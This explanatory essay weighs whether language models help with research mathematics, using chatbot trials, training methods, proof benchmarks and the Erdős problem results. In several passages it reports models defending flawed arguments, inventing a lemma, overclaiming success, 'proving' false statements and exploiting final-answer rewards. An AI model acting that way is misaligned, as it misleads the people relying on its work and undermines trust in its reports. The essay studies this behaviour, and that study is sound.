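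The neutral retest suggests that the wording mattered, but Karagila ran it only once. A model can give different answers to the same question on different days, as Pruss found when Gemini contradicted itself. The retest is also poor evidence that ChatGPT can check a proof, because a program that approved every published theorem would have given the same verdict. To test both points, Karagila would have needed to ask about this proof and a similar one with a real error, using both wordings several times for each.

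Hamkins complained that chatbots defended their own bad arguments, which is slightly different from ChatGPT defending its criticism of somebody else's good one. The closest match is Pruss's exchange about Cantor's theorem, in which Gemini used an axiom Pruss had forbidden and then made excuses for it. Gemini's story about a deleted lemma is similar. These cases make Hamkins's description believable, since two people working in or near his field ran into much the same behaviour within weeks of him. In one exception, Gemini's "thinking" mode dropped a false claim as soon as Karagila asked for a reference.

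The trials also support what Hamkins said about wrong answers that look like proofs, but they don't support "basically zero", since Pruss did get some help. They can't show how often chatbots help or fail, because two people chose which few conversations to write up, and a correct answer is less likely to prompt a blog post. Karagila also wasn't a neutral observer. He expected AI to be useful one day, but thought that for now it was at best a way of finding sources. According to his *Blog posts from 2026*, by October he was urging readers to be very angry at OpenAI.

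The choice of models also limits what these tests show. Karagila's longest exchange was with a free model and Pruss used default settings, while Hamkins said he had tried paid systems. A stronger model might have done better, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Pruss's first question, although it was the "Pro" mode that invented a lemma for Karagila. Both men also asked questions that already had answers, whereas Hamkins was talking about help with problems that set theorists hadn't solved.

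## Do language models only imitate proofs?

Bad answers from a few chatbots in one winter can't show whether the fault lay in those models or in the way developers build all of them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hamkins gave a reason to suspect the method itself. His argument comes to this:

1. Developers design language models to write something that looks like a correct argument, which is a different goal from writing a correct argument.
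2. An argument can look correct without being correct.
3. So a model's mathematics is unreliable, and a reader who isn't sceptical can easily fall for it.
4. The methods rely too much on words and too little on concepts, so perhaps they can't produce real insight.

Hamkins asserted the first three steps and only wondered about the last. A wrong argument can look right, which makes errors possible, but how common they are depends on who checks the argument. A student can get a page of confident but wrong algebra past a friend, but the easiest way to satisfy a referee who checks every line is usually to be right. So how often a model makes errors depends greatly on what kind of reader, if any, it has to satisfy during training.

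### A beautifully typeset mistake

Hamkins learned to distrust appearances as an undergraduate at Caltech. LaTeX, the program mathematicians use to typeset their papers, was fairly new, and he began writing his homework in it. The pages looked beautiful to him, but his grades were terrible. Until then he had seen typesetting like that only in published books, where the mathematics was almost always right. He had stopped being critical of anything that looked that way, so he missed his own "bonehead mistakes".

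A small calculation with invented numbers shows what happened. Suppose a reader comes across 100 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, and that 90 of the correct proofs are polished but only 10 of the wrong ones. A polished proof then has a 90% chance of being correct. Now give everyone LaTeX, or a chatbot, so that 90 of the wrong proofs are polished too. Of the 180 polished proofs, only half are correct, which is what the reader would have guessed without looking. In general,

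odds of being correct, given polish = odds beforehand × P(polished | correct) / P(polished | wrong)

The last fraction is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. A proof's polish is evidence that it is correct only if correct proofs are polished more often than wrong ones.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how much mathematicians rely on such evidence. An experienced reader forms an impression of an argument, which they call its "smell", well before checking the steps. This works fairly well for human authors, because people with poor intuition for a subject tend to make superficial errors that reveal it. An AI-generated argument can look flawless and still contain a basic error, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

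This part of Hamkins's warning doesn't depend on a theory of how models work, only on their bad proofs being as fluent as their good ones. But his claim about what developers design the models to do has to be tested against each stage of training separately.

### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

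L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, p_θ is the probability the model gave to that word, and the sum runs over every position in the text. A position adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

The formula doesn't measure whether a proof is valid. If a training text contains the false proof about primes, the model scores better for predicting its invalid step, "no prime smaller than N divides N". At this stage Hamkins's premise is close to literally true.

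Tanswell and Berg draw the same conclusion as Hamkins in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. In their view, this kind of training uses only the form of the text and not its meaning or truth, so the model also produces its output without regard to truth. They quote the well-known description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot".

However, the training formula can encourage a model to learn logic even though logic isn't part of the formula. Most published proofs are correct, so a model that keeps track of what follows from what should predict the next line better than one that doesn't. For example, a model that can divide will do better at guessing what comes after "30,031 = 59 ×". The formula still doesn't guarantee that a model learns to do this.

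Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the premise may fit this training best, because a rater who doesn't check a proof line by line rewards it for looking correct. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to human ratings that favoured persuasive answers over true ones.

### Scoring the final answer

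In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Training that scores only the final answer is no longer imitation, because a fluent solution with the wrong answer scores 0. But a bad argument can still get full marks. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model might cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and get 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong, so over many problems training would discourage it. Training is much less likely to weed out shortcuts that usually work, such as checking a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues.

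*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards with separate assessments of the reasoning and found that lucky guesses received about as much reward as good solutions, while good reasoning that just missed the answer received little more than thoroughly bad work. In another experiment, on logic questions, a model trained only on final answers got 91% of them right, but a GPT model judged only 22% of its reasoning sound. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that rewarding steps that a program could check raised the share of sound reasoning to 76% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 93%. An AI judge isn't an ideal measure of soundness, but the gap is very large.

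Final-answer scoring may also explain why a model rarely answers "I couldn't solve this." That answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1.

Hamkins is therefore wrong about the goal at this stage, which is to reach a correct answer rather than to look convincing. But he is right that nothing requires the argument to be valid, and most of his own questions don't have a numerical answer that a program could check.

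### Scoring the whole proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek cite both weaknesses as reasons to score the proof itself. They began by training a model to grade proofs. Mathematical experts marked sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The model's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' mark and s′ was the model's.

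Under this scheme, a grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check that the faults existed and justified the mark, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs, and ran into a problem that Hamkins would recognise. When they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. Yet it could repair faults that the grader pointed out. Their remedy was to make honesty pay. If the reply followed the required format, the model earned

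R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its self-criticism)

A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the model describes the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

For the hardest competition problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts gave its answers to the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real gaps in its own proof.

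A system built on a language model therefore doesn't inevitably defend bad proofs. DeepSeek published this work in November 2025, a month before the interview came out, so Hamkins's account of what developers design models to do was already incomplete. The chatbots he used may still not have had any such training.

His premise still holds here in a weaker form. The model is still rewarded for proofs that look right, but they have to look right to a grader that checks for errors. The grader is a language model with its own weaknesses. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which describes a similar change from scoring answers to scoring proofs, warns that proof scores are more vulnerable to quirks of the judge.

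### Letting Lean decide

The premise fails when models are trained with Lean checking their proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several systems that learn this way, including Kimina Prover, whose reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof. An argument that only looks like a proof gets no reward, however well written. Lean can also score individual steps, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) found that rewarding both the steps and the whole proof worked better than rewarding either alone.

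The formal statement of a theorem can still be wrong. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version accidentally allows zero, a model can "refute" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will certify the refutation.

Hamkins's exemption for Lean was about how people use a model. Lean can also be used to train a model, which may later write proofs in ordinary prose with nothing to check them. It is harder to say how much of the rigor learned from Lean carries over to those proofs.

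### What graders found in 2025 and 2026

We can't tell how good a model's proofs are just from knowing what its training rewards. In spring 2025 they were very bad. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of their release so that the solutions couldn't be in the training data. Eleven models eventually attempted each problem four times. Four experts marked the attempts out of seven points, with two experts on each problem.

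The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always wrote that they had succeeded, except in two attempts where OpenAI's o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof.

The errors also reflected final-answer training. Models often checked small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. Many put a box around a final answer, as they had been trained to do, even when the problem asked only for a proof. When one problem asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number had it, but then put only the number 2 in the box.

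These results fit Hamkins's description well, and they are roughly what he would have seen if he tried his models in the first half of 2025. Models have since improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team behind MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 edition of the same Olympiad, again on new problems. A panel of AI judges marked the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. A system that could only copy the look of a proof would not get 98% from people who read the steps.

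AI graders also improved. In *Proof or Bluff?*, some inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. On the 2026 problems, GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same marks as the human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 was more generous, giving its own proofs 59% when the reviewers gave them 47%.

Proofs are easier to grade with a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that even a cheap model can then be good enough for pass-or-fail marking. Open problems have no reference solution, but a model can still be a useful critic if it produces something that people can check for themselves, such as a counterexample. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich gives figures for counterexamples to statements in mathematics papers posted online. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had an error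 that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had one that was easy to fix. Among 137 papers from August and September, those shares fell to about 1.5% and 16%. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may account for some of the drop. This is close to what Evans did for Hamkins's chess positions.

### Proving what isn't true

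Olympiad contestants are given true statements to prove. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, so how a model responds to a false statement matters at least as much as whether it can prove a true one.

To test this in *BrokenMath*, Petrov and colleagues collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and had a model turn each into a plausible but false statement. An Olympiad medallist revised the altered problems and discarded the poor ones, leaving 504. For instance, a problem that involved proving that a certain polynomial has a non-real root was changed to proving that it has none. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time, then assessed whether each of ten models had noticed that the statements were false.

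GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 22% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 48% when it couldn't. So a model is most likely to accept a false statement on the hardest questions, which are the ones a researcher would most want help with.

*Beyond Benchmarks* includes a harder version of the test, which uses 87 false statements that the team made by altering claims from recent research papers. A model passed if it spotted the falsehood or said it couldn't prove the statement.

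| Model (by May 2026) | 2026 Olympiad proofs | Final answers to research questions | False research statements it declined to "prove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 58% | 4.5% |

The last column is the best recent evidence for Hamkins's warning. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more than half of the research questions, yet it offered proofs of nearly all the false statements. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on the Olympiad but still tried to prove most of the false statements. Writing a correct proof and recognizing that no proof exists are evidently different skills, and for a time the models improved much faster at the first. But GPT-5.5 almost doubled its predecessor's score, so the weakness can be reduced.

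The test was also artificial in that each model got a single request, with no follow-up and no tools. A mathematician can ask whether the statement is true before asking for a proof. In *BrokenMath*, telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first cut its rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points. Retraining a small model on examples of good behaviour cut its rate only from 56% to 51%.

### Why models defend errors, and why they give way

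Sycophancy explains why a model accepts a false theorem, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would tell Hamkins that a faulty argument was "totally fine", or why ChatGPT kept finding fault with Karagila's correct proof.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, looked for a single explanation of why models both cling to their answers and abandon them when criticized. Unlike a person, a model can be asked for its confidence with no memory of its first answer, which let the researchers isolate the effect of having already chosen. They found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had picked it, and then resisted changing it. The same models also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The same model can therefore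 keep its answer in one exchange and abandon it in the next, depending on which tendency is stronger.

*BrokenMath* offers similar evidence. When Petrov and colleagues edited a conversation to make a false theorem look like the model's own suggestion, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 16 percentage points.

The length of the reply also seems to matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested how small models responded to a challenge that gave no reason to doubt their answer. When the models had to reply briefly, caving in and correcting a real mistake were the same tendency, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When they had room to reason, the two became distinct, and in most settings correction became the larger effect. Telling one small model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference to its short replies. If the same holds for larger models, a user who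 gets a quick "it's totally fine" might do better with a mode that thinks longer.

None of this quite covers Hamkins's case. He said he pointed out the exact error, whereas the challenges in *Room to Reconsider* contained no information, and its questions were multiple choice. Researchers have shown that models cling to their answers and that training can reduce this. A controlled test in which an expert explains a specific flaw in a model's research-level proof would be much closer to his case.

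### Insight without understanding

Suppose that models became completely reliable. Hamkins could still doubt that they grasp the concepts well enough to produce insight.

Tanswell and Berg defend a related view, that a proof from a language model could never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model was. They point out that mathematicians require more than reliability from a proof. For example, the Miller–Rabin test can show that a huge number is almost certainly prime, with less risk of error than many long proofs carry, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

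They also doubt that a model's concepts are the same as ours. A model might use a term correctly in every case anyone has tried and then, in a new case, use it differently from how people do. The mistake about infinite-dimensional categories that Riehl kept encountering could be an example.

If a model writes out its proof and an expert follows every line, the expert doesn't have to trust the model. Tanswell and Berg discuss the proposal that a proof should convince a relevant expert through its steps alone, and a good proof does that whoever or whatever wrote it. They answer that a model's proofs are harder to check than a person's, so checking can't justify them. That difficulty is a good reason to check slowly, but it doesn't show that a short argument is still unjustified after several experts have read and accepted it.

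The formal definition of proof supports this reply. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Under this definition, whether something is a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or what they understood. Nesterov adds that mathematicians have never really written that way, and a definition that ignores understanding may leave out much of what they value. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but give the reader little sense of why the result is true or where else the idea might work.

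An odorless proof would disappoint Hamkins even if it was correct. People can find out whether AI proofs have to be odorless by reading them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes about 372 AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the clever ideas in them, once they understood those ideas. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. On his account, the ideas are already in the papers, whether or not the system that wrote them understood anything.

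A reader would learn just as much from Blass and colleagues' trick of inserting zeros into an infinite sum if a machine had thought of it. If Hamkins uses "insight" to mean what a reader can learn from a proof, a language model could provide it, and new results could settle his doubt. If he means a state of mind in whoever finds the proof, no result could settle his doubt, but a model without that state of mind could still help him with his work.

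## The Erdős problems: how many AI answers were right

Hamkins wanted help with unsolved mathematics, and the best evidence on how well AI models do at it comes from a public list of problems posed by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős included unsolved questions in many of his papers and offered cash prizes for some of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched ErdosProblems.com to collect the problems and track who had solved them. By early 2026 the site held 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

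The list is a convenient test of AI because it has hundreds of questions, many only a sentence or two long, and volunteers on the site's forum closely check every claimed solution. But "open" is a loose label here. According to Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

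### Forgotten solutions and four new results

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. People had missed these papers, and the model did not solve the problems itself. Bubeck and colleagues say it found them because it searches by concept rather than by wording, so it can find a result that another field describes in different language. If they are right, that counts a little against Hamkins's view that the models rely too much on words.

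People can easily mistake an answer that follows from published work for a new discovery. Some people on social media credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, until Feng and colleagues pointed out that the answer follows from a theorem Erdős had published with D. J. Newman before he asked the question.

The November 2025 case studies by Bubeck and colleagues also include four new mathematical results. One concerns an Erdős problem. The others concern the limits of online algorithms (programs that must decide before seeing all their input), small patterns inside branching networks, and changing networks (an open problem from a conference on learning theory). Bubeck and colleagues say that an expert guides the model, which may then propose ideas or write a whole proof. The human authors verified all four results and call them modest.

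Two warm-up experiments in the same collection show more precisely what a person might contribute. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved that the drops in height never get bigger from one step to the next if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change. Bubeck asked the model to improve that limit, and after 17.5 minutes it gave a correct proof for 1.5/L. A later version of the paper, which Bubeck didn't show the model, had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck supplied the problem and a paper to build on, and he checked the proof, but he gave the model no idea for it.

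The physicist Alex Lupsasca had to guide GPT-5 Pro to a correct answer. He asked it for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, and it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it the same problem in flat space, which it solved, and then the original, which it now solved too. He knew this was the right warm-up because he had already worked out the answer himself.

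The paper's introduction warns that GPT-5 "can confidently make mistakes, ardently defend them", and confuse itself and its users, which is the same complaint Hamkins made six weeks later. Seven of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

### Aletheia's answers to 700 problems

Case studies of successes don't show how often a model fails. Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, counted the failures as well. Between 2 and 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes an answer in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in AI verifier judges whether it is correct.

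212 answers passed the verifier. Human mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, then quickly cut these to 27. Specialists studied those closely and consulted outsiders about whether the results were new.

| Stage | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers its verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
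| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Technically correct | 63 (31.5%) |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 (6.5%) |
| New, as far as anyone could tell | 4 (2%) |

In the last three rows, the 63 include the 13, which include the 4. Another 12 answers were too ambiguous to mark, sometimes because the question was open-ended.

Fifty answers were therefore valid mathematics but didn't address the intended problem. Often Aletheia had read a technical term in a legitimate sense that the site didn't intend, or the problem was too easy because the site or Erdős had left out a condition. Of the remaining 13 answers, five pointed to a solution in the literature. Another four were proofs that Aletheia seemed to have found independently, but after somebody else. One of these was for problem 397, which is essentially a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test that a commenter on a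 web forum had called "too easy".

The four new answers are small, and Problem 654 is a fair example. The question is whether, among any n points with no four on a circle, at least one must have almost n different distances to the others. In Aletheia's counterexample, half the points are on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, in mirror-image pairs around the place where the lines cross. Each point is equally far from both members of any pair on the other line, so the n/2 points on that line give only n/4 different distances, and the total stays below 3n/4. Placing the points at powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other ensures that no four are on a circle.

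This is correct and neat, and it took no advanced mathematics. Erdős had also asked the question with the extra condition that no three points are on a line, and Aletheia got that version wrong. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four answers would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They make an exception for problem 1051, about when an infinite sum of fractions is irrational, which they consider slightly non-trivial. People later extended it into a paper with Aletheia's help.

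The table makes the marking look more clear-cut than it was. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four passed it, but the fifth objected to a step that Aletheia had justified only by mentioning "standard comparison theorems". They never agreed, and used the output of another run for the paper.

Two problems were close to Hamkins's own field. Problem 591 is about colouring the links between members of an infinite ordinal red or blue. Aletheia correctly found that set theorists had settled it, but added a further claim with an invalid argument. A different internal model gave a proof of a strengthened version of problem 75, which is about infinite networks, but one step was invalid. The team could repair the proof only by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which is that no infinity lies between that of the counting numbers and that of the points on a line. The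 standard axioms, ZFC, neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, so a proof that depends on it as an unstated assumption doesn't establish its conclusion from those axioms. The site's wording of the problem also differed from what Erdős had intended.

### What a user without a filter would have met

The percentages in the table cover only answers that passed Aletheia's verifier. Nobody reports marking the 488 it rejected. If all of those were wrong, 625 of the 700 answers (89%) were flawed, 9% were technically correct, and fewer than 2% were correct for the intended question. The verifier may have rejected a few good answers, so the true figures could be somewhat better.

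*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia merely looked up, and because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The figure is still informative as a measure of what a user would have seen.

Suppose a mathematician had put ten problems of this kind to Aletheia and read every answer. If the problems are equally hard and the answers independent, the chance of not getting a single answer that is correct for the intended question is

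(1 − 13/700)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Only 6.5% of the answers that passed the verifier's filter were good, so even a mathematician who read ten of them would have had about a 51% chance, (1 − 0.065)¹⁰, of finding no good answer. The team had to mark 50 answers on average to get one new result, which would probably have been minor.

This closely matches what Hamkins reported, and Feng and colleagues ran their test in the same month his interview came out. More than two-thirds of the filtered answers were "garbage" in his sense. Aletheia was a specialised agent, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have done worse. But the comparison is rough, because nobody knows how hard Hamkins's questions were.

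The team took longer to find out whether an answer had already been published and whether it addressed the right question than to decide whether it was correct. At one point they had counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature, and it fell again after they posted the paper, when Wouter van Doorn noticed that the argument for problem 935 matched a comment he had left on another problem's page. The team warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce something from its training data without naming the source, although van Doorn's comment was too recent to have been in that data.

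### Problem 728 and a proof in Lean

A month after the Aletheia run, a different approach dealt with the part of the checking that worried Hamkins. Problem 728 is to determine how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 work, because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. In this case a + b exceeds n by 2.

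On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a solution to Erdős Problem #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in prose, which Harmonic's Aristotle system had used to produce a proof in Lean. People on the forum accepted the proof but not that it solved the problem, because the question on the site was vague and Barreto's version was probably not what Erdős had meant. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the intended version. It answered that it did, and two days after the announcement Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of that version too. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI on its own.

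The theorem is that the excess can be around any fixed multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even if a and b both have to stay well below n. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. Write C(r, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from r. The problem then reduces to finding an m for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).
2. Check this one prime at a time. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For instance, C(10, 5) = 252 = 2² × 3² × 7, and adding 5 to 5 in base 2 takes two carries.
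3. Primes above 2k cause no trouble. For each smaller prime, look for an m with many large digits in base p, which force carries, and with no unusually high power of p dividing any of the next k numbers.
4. Count the values of m between M and 2M that fail one of these conditions for some prime. When M is large enough, there are fewer failures than candidates, so at least one m works for every prime.

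Lean checked every step, so it didn't matter how convincing GPT-5.2 Pro's prose sounded. But people still had to settle what the question was, and someone on the forum searched for an earlier solution and found none. Sothanaphan then turned the Lean code into something mathematicians could read, with ChatGPT's help.

They also had to judge how original the proof was, because Lean had shown only that the theorem was true. The method resembles earlier work by Carl Pomerance. When he heard about the proof, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by adapting his own 2015 paper, and he then did so. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses how closely the argument follows earlier work.

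Google DeepMind applied the same kind of check to a much larger batch. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus starts with a proof sketch in Lean with gaps. Several AI agents edit the gaps and pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained on Lean proofs. Other agents rate the unfinished sketches, and the most promising ones go to another round. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

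Nine of the 353 attempts succeeded, a failure rate of more than 97%. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. But nobody had to read the 344 bad proofs to find the nine good ones. Experts could also learn from the failures. According to The Decoder, a formal sketch shows which goals are still unproved, so an expert can go straight to those without rechecking the rest.

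### The unit-distance conjecture

These results would have impressed few mathematicians outside the problems' specialities. In April 2026, Bloom posted a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly because the AI solutions had led people to assume that every Erdős problem was trivial. An internal OpenAI model solved one of the ten a month later.

One Erdős problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. In 1946, Erdős got more pairs by rescaling the grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, most points have 12 others at distance exactly 5, because 5² equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes these distances 1, which gives nearly 6n pairs. Other distances can give even more pairs,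 but the gain grows extremely slowly as n increases.

Erdős conjectured that for any ε above 0, however small, n points have at most n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs once n is large enough. The OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above 0, there are sets of n points, with n as large as you like, that have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

The idea comes from algebraic number theory. Each grid point represents a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Other primes that factor this way give more unit steps. Erdős's construction in effect keeps this number system fixed and uses more and more primes.

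The model did the reverse. It fixed the primes and used an endless sequence of ever larger number systems, called number fields, each of which adds solutions of some polynomial equation to the fractions. In suitable fields, one prime breaks into more and more factors, and the different ways of choosing among the factors give more and more unit steps. (Strictly, these factors are ideals, which stand in for numbers, and not every choice gives a step.)

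The size of a field is its degree, which we can write as 2f. The construction gives at most A^f points and, ignoring a factor of 2, at least B^f unit-distance pairs, where A and B don't depend on f. If B is greater than A, then

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log B / log A)

The exponent is above 1 and stays the same however large f becomes, which the conjecture rules out. If A were 100 and B were 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. To keep A and B fixed, the fields must not become too sparse as they grow. Golod and Shafarevich had found how to build such a sequence of fields decades earlier, and other number theorists had learned to control which primes break up in it.

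The tools existed, but experts had good reasons not to try them here. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes comments by each of its nine authors. Will Sawin explains that if you replace Erdős's number system with any single larger one, the natural calculation gives the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields. He thought of letting their degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" and got nowhere.

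People checked the proof in the ordinary way. Lijie Chen of OpenAI had run the model, and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the result. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory, and he soon decided the proof was correct. The nine authors cut the argument to a few pages, partly because Sawin noticed that one prime is enough where the model had used many. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

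The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then raised it to 1.014. Ignoring constants, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits for n^(1+ε) to be twice as large as n with the first exponent, but only 22 digits with Sawin's. He tightened every step, for instance by letting the chosen primes break up less completely, which makes suitable fields much easier to find. The best known upper limit is still 4/3, so the true exponent is somewhere between 1.014 and 4/3.

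Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He was still relieved that it disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a counterexample might turn up after a lot of trying. He guessed that an expert would have needed only a fairly short list of hints to find the construction. Arul Shankar, who read the model's recorded reasoning, was more impressed. Most of that reasoning was an attempt to build a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, and he concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Hamkins had wondered whether such a system could produce genuine insight, and Shankar's conclusion implies that this one did.

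### Many failures and some discoveries

Wood warned that the disproof doesn't show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. She is right, but those failures don't make the disproof any less correct. Litt said that a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from running a model through entire lists of problems and keeping whatever it solves. Even a 2% success rate yields 20 results from a list of 1,000 problems, provided that a person or a proof checker like Lean can identify the correct ones.

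A mathematician using a chatbot is in a much worse position. Because he has only the few problems he cares about, sees every wrong answer, and has to find each error himself, a 2% success rate is hard for him to distinguish from zero.

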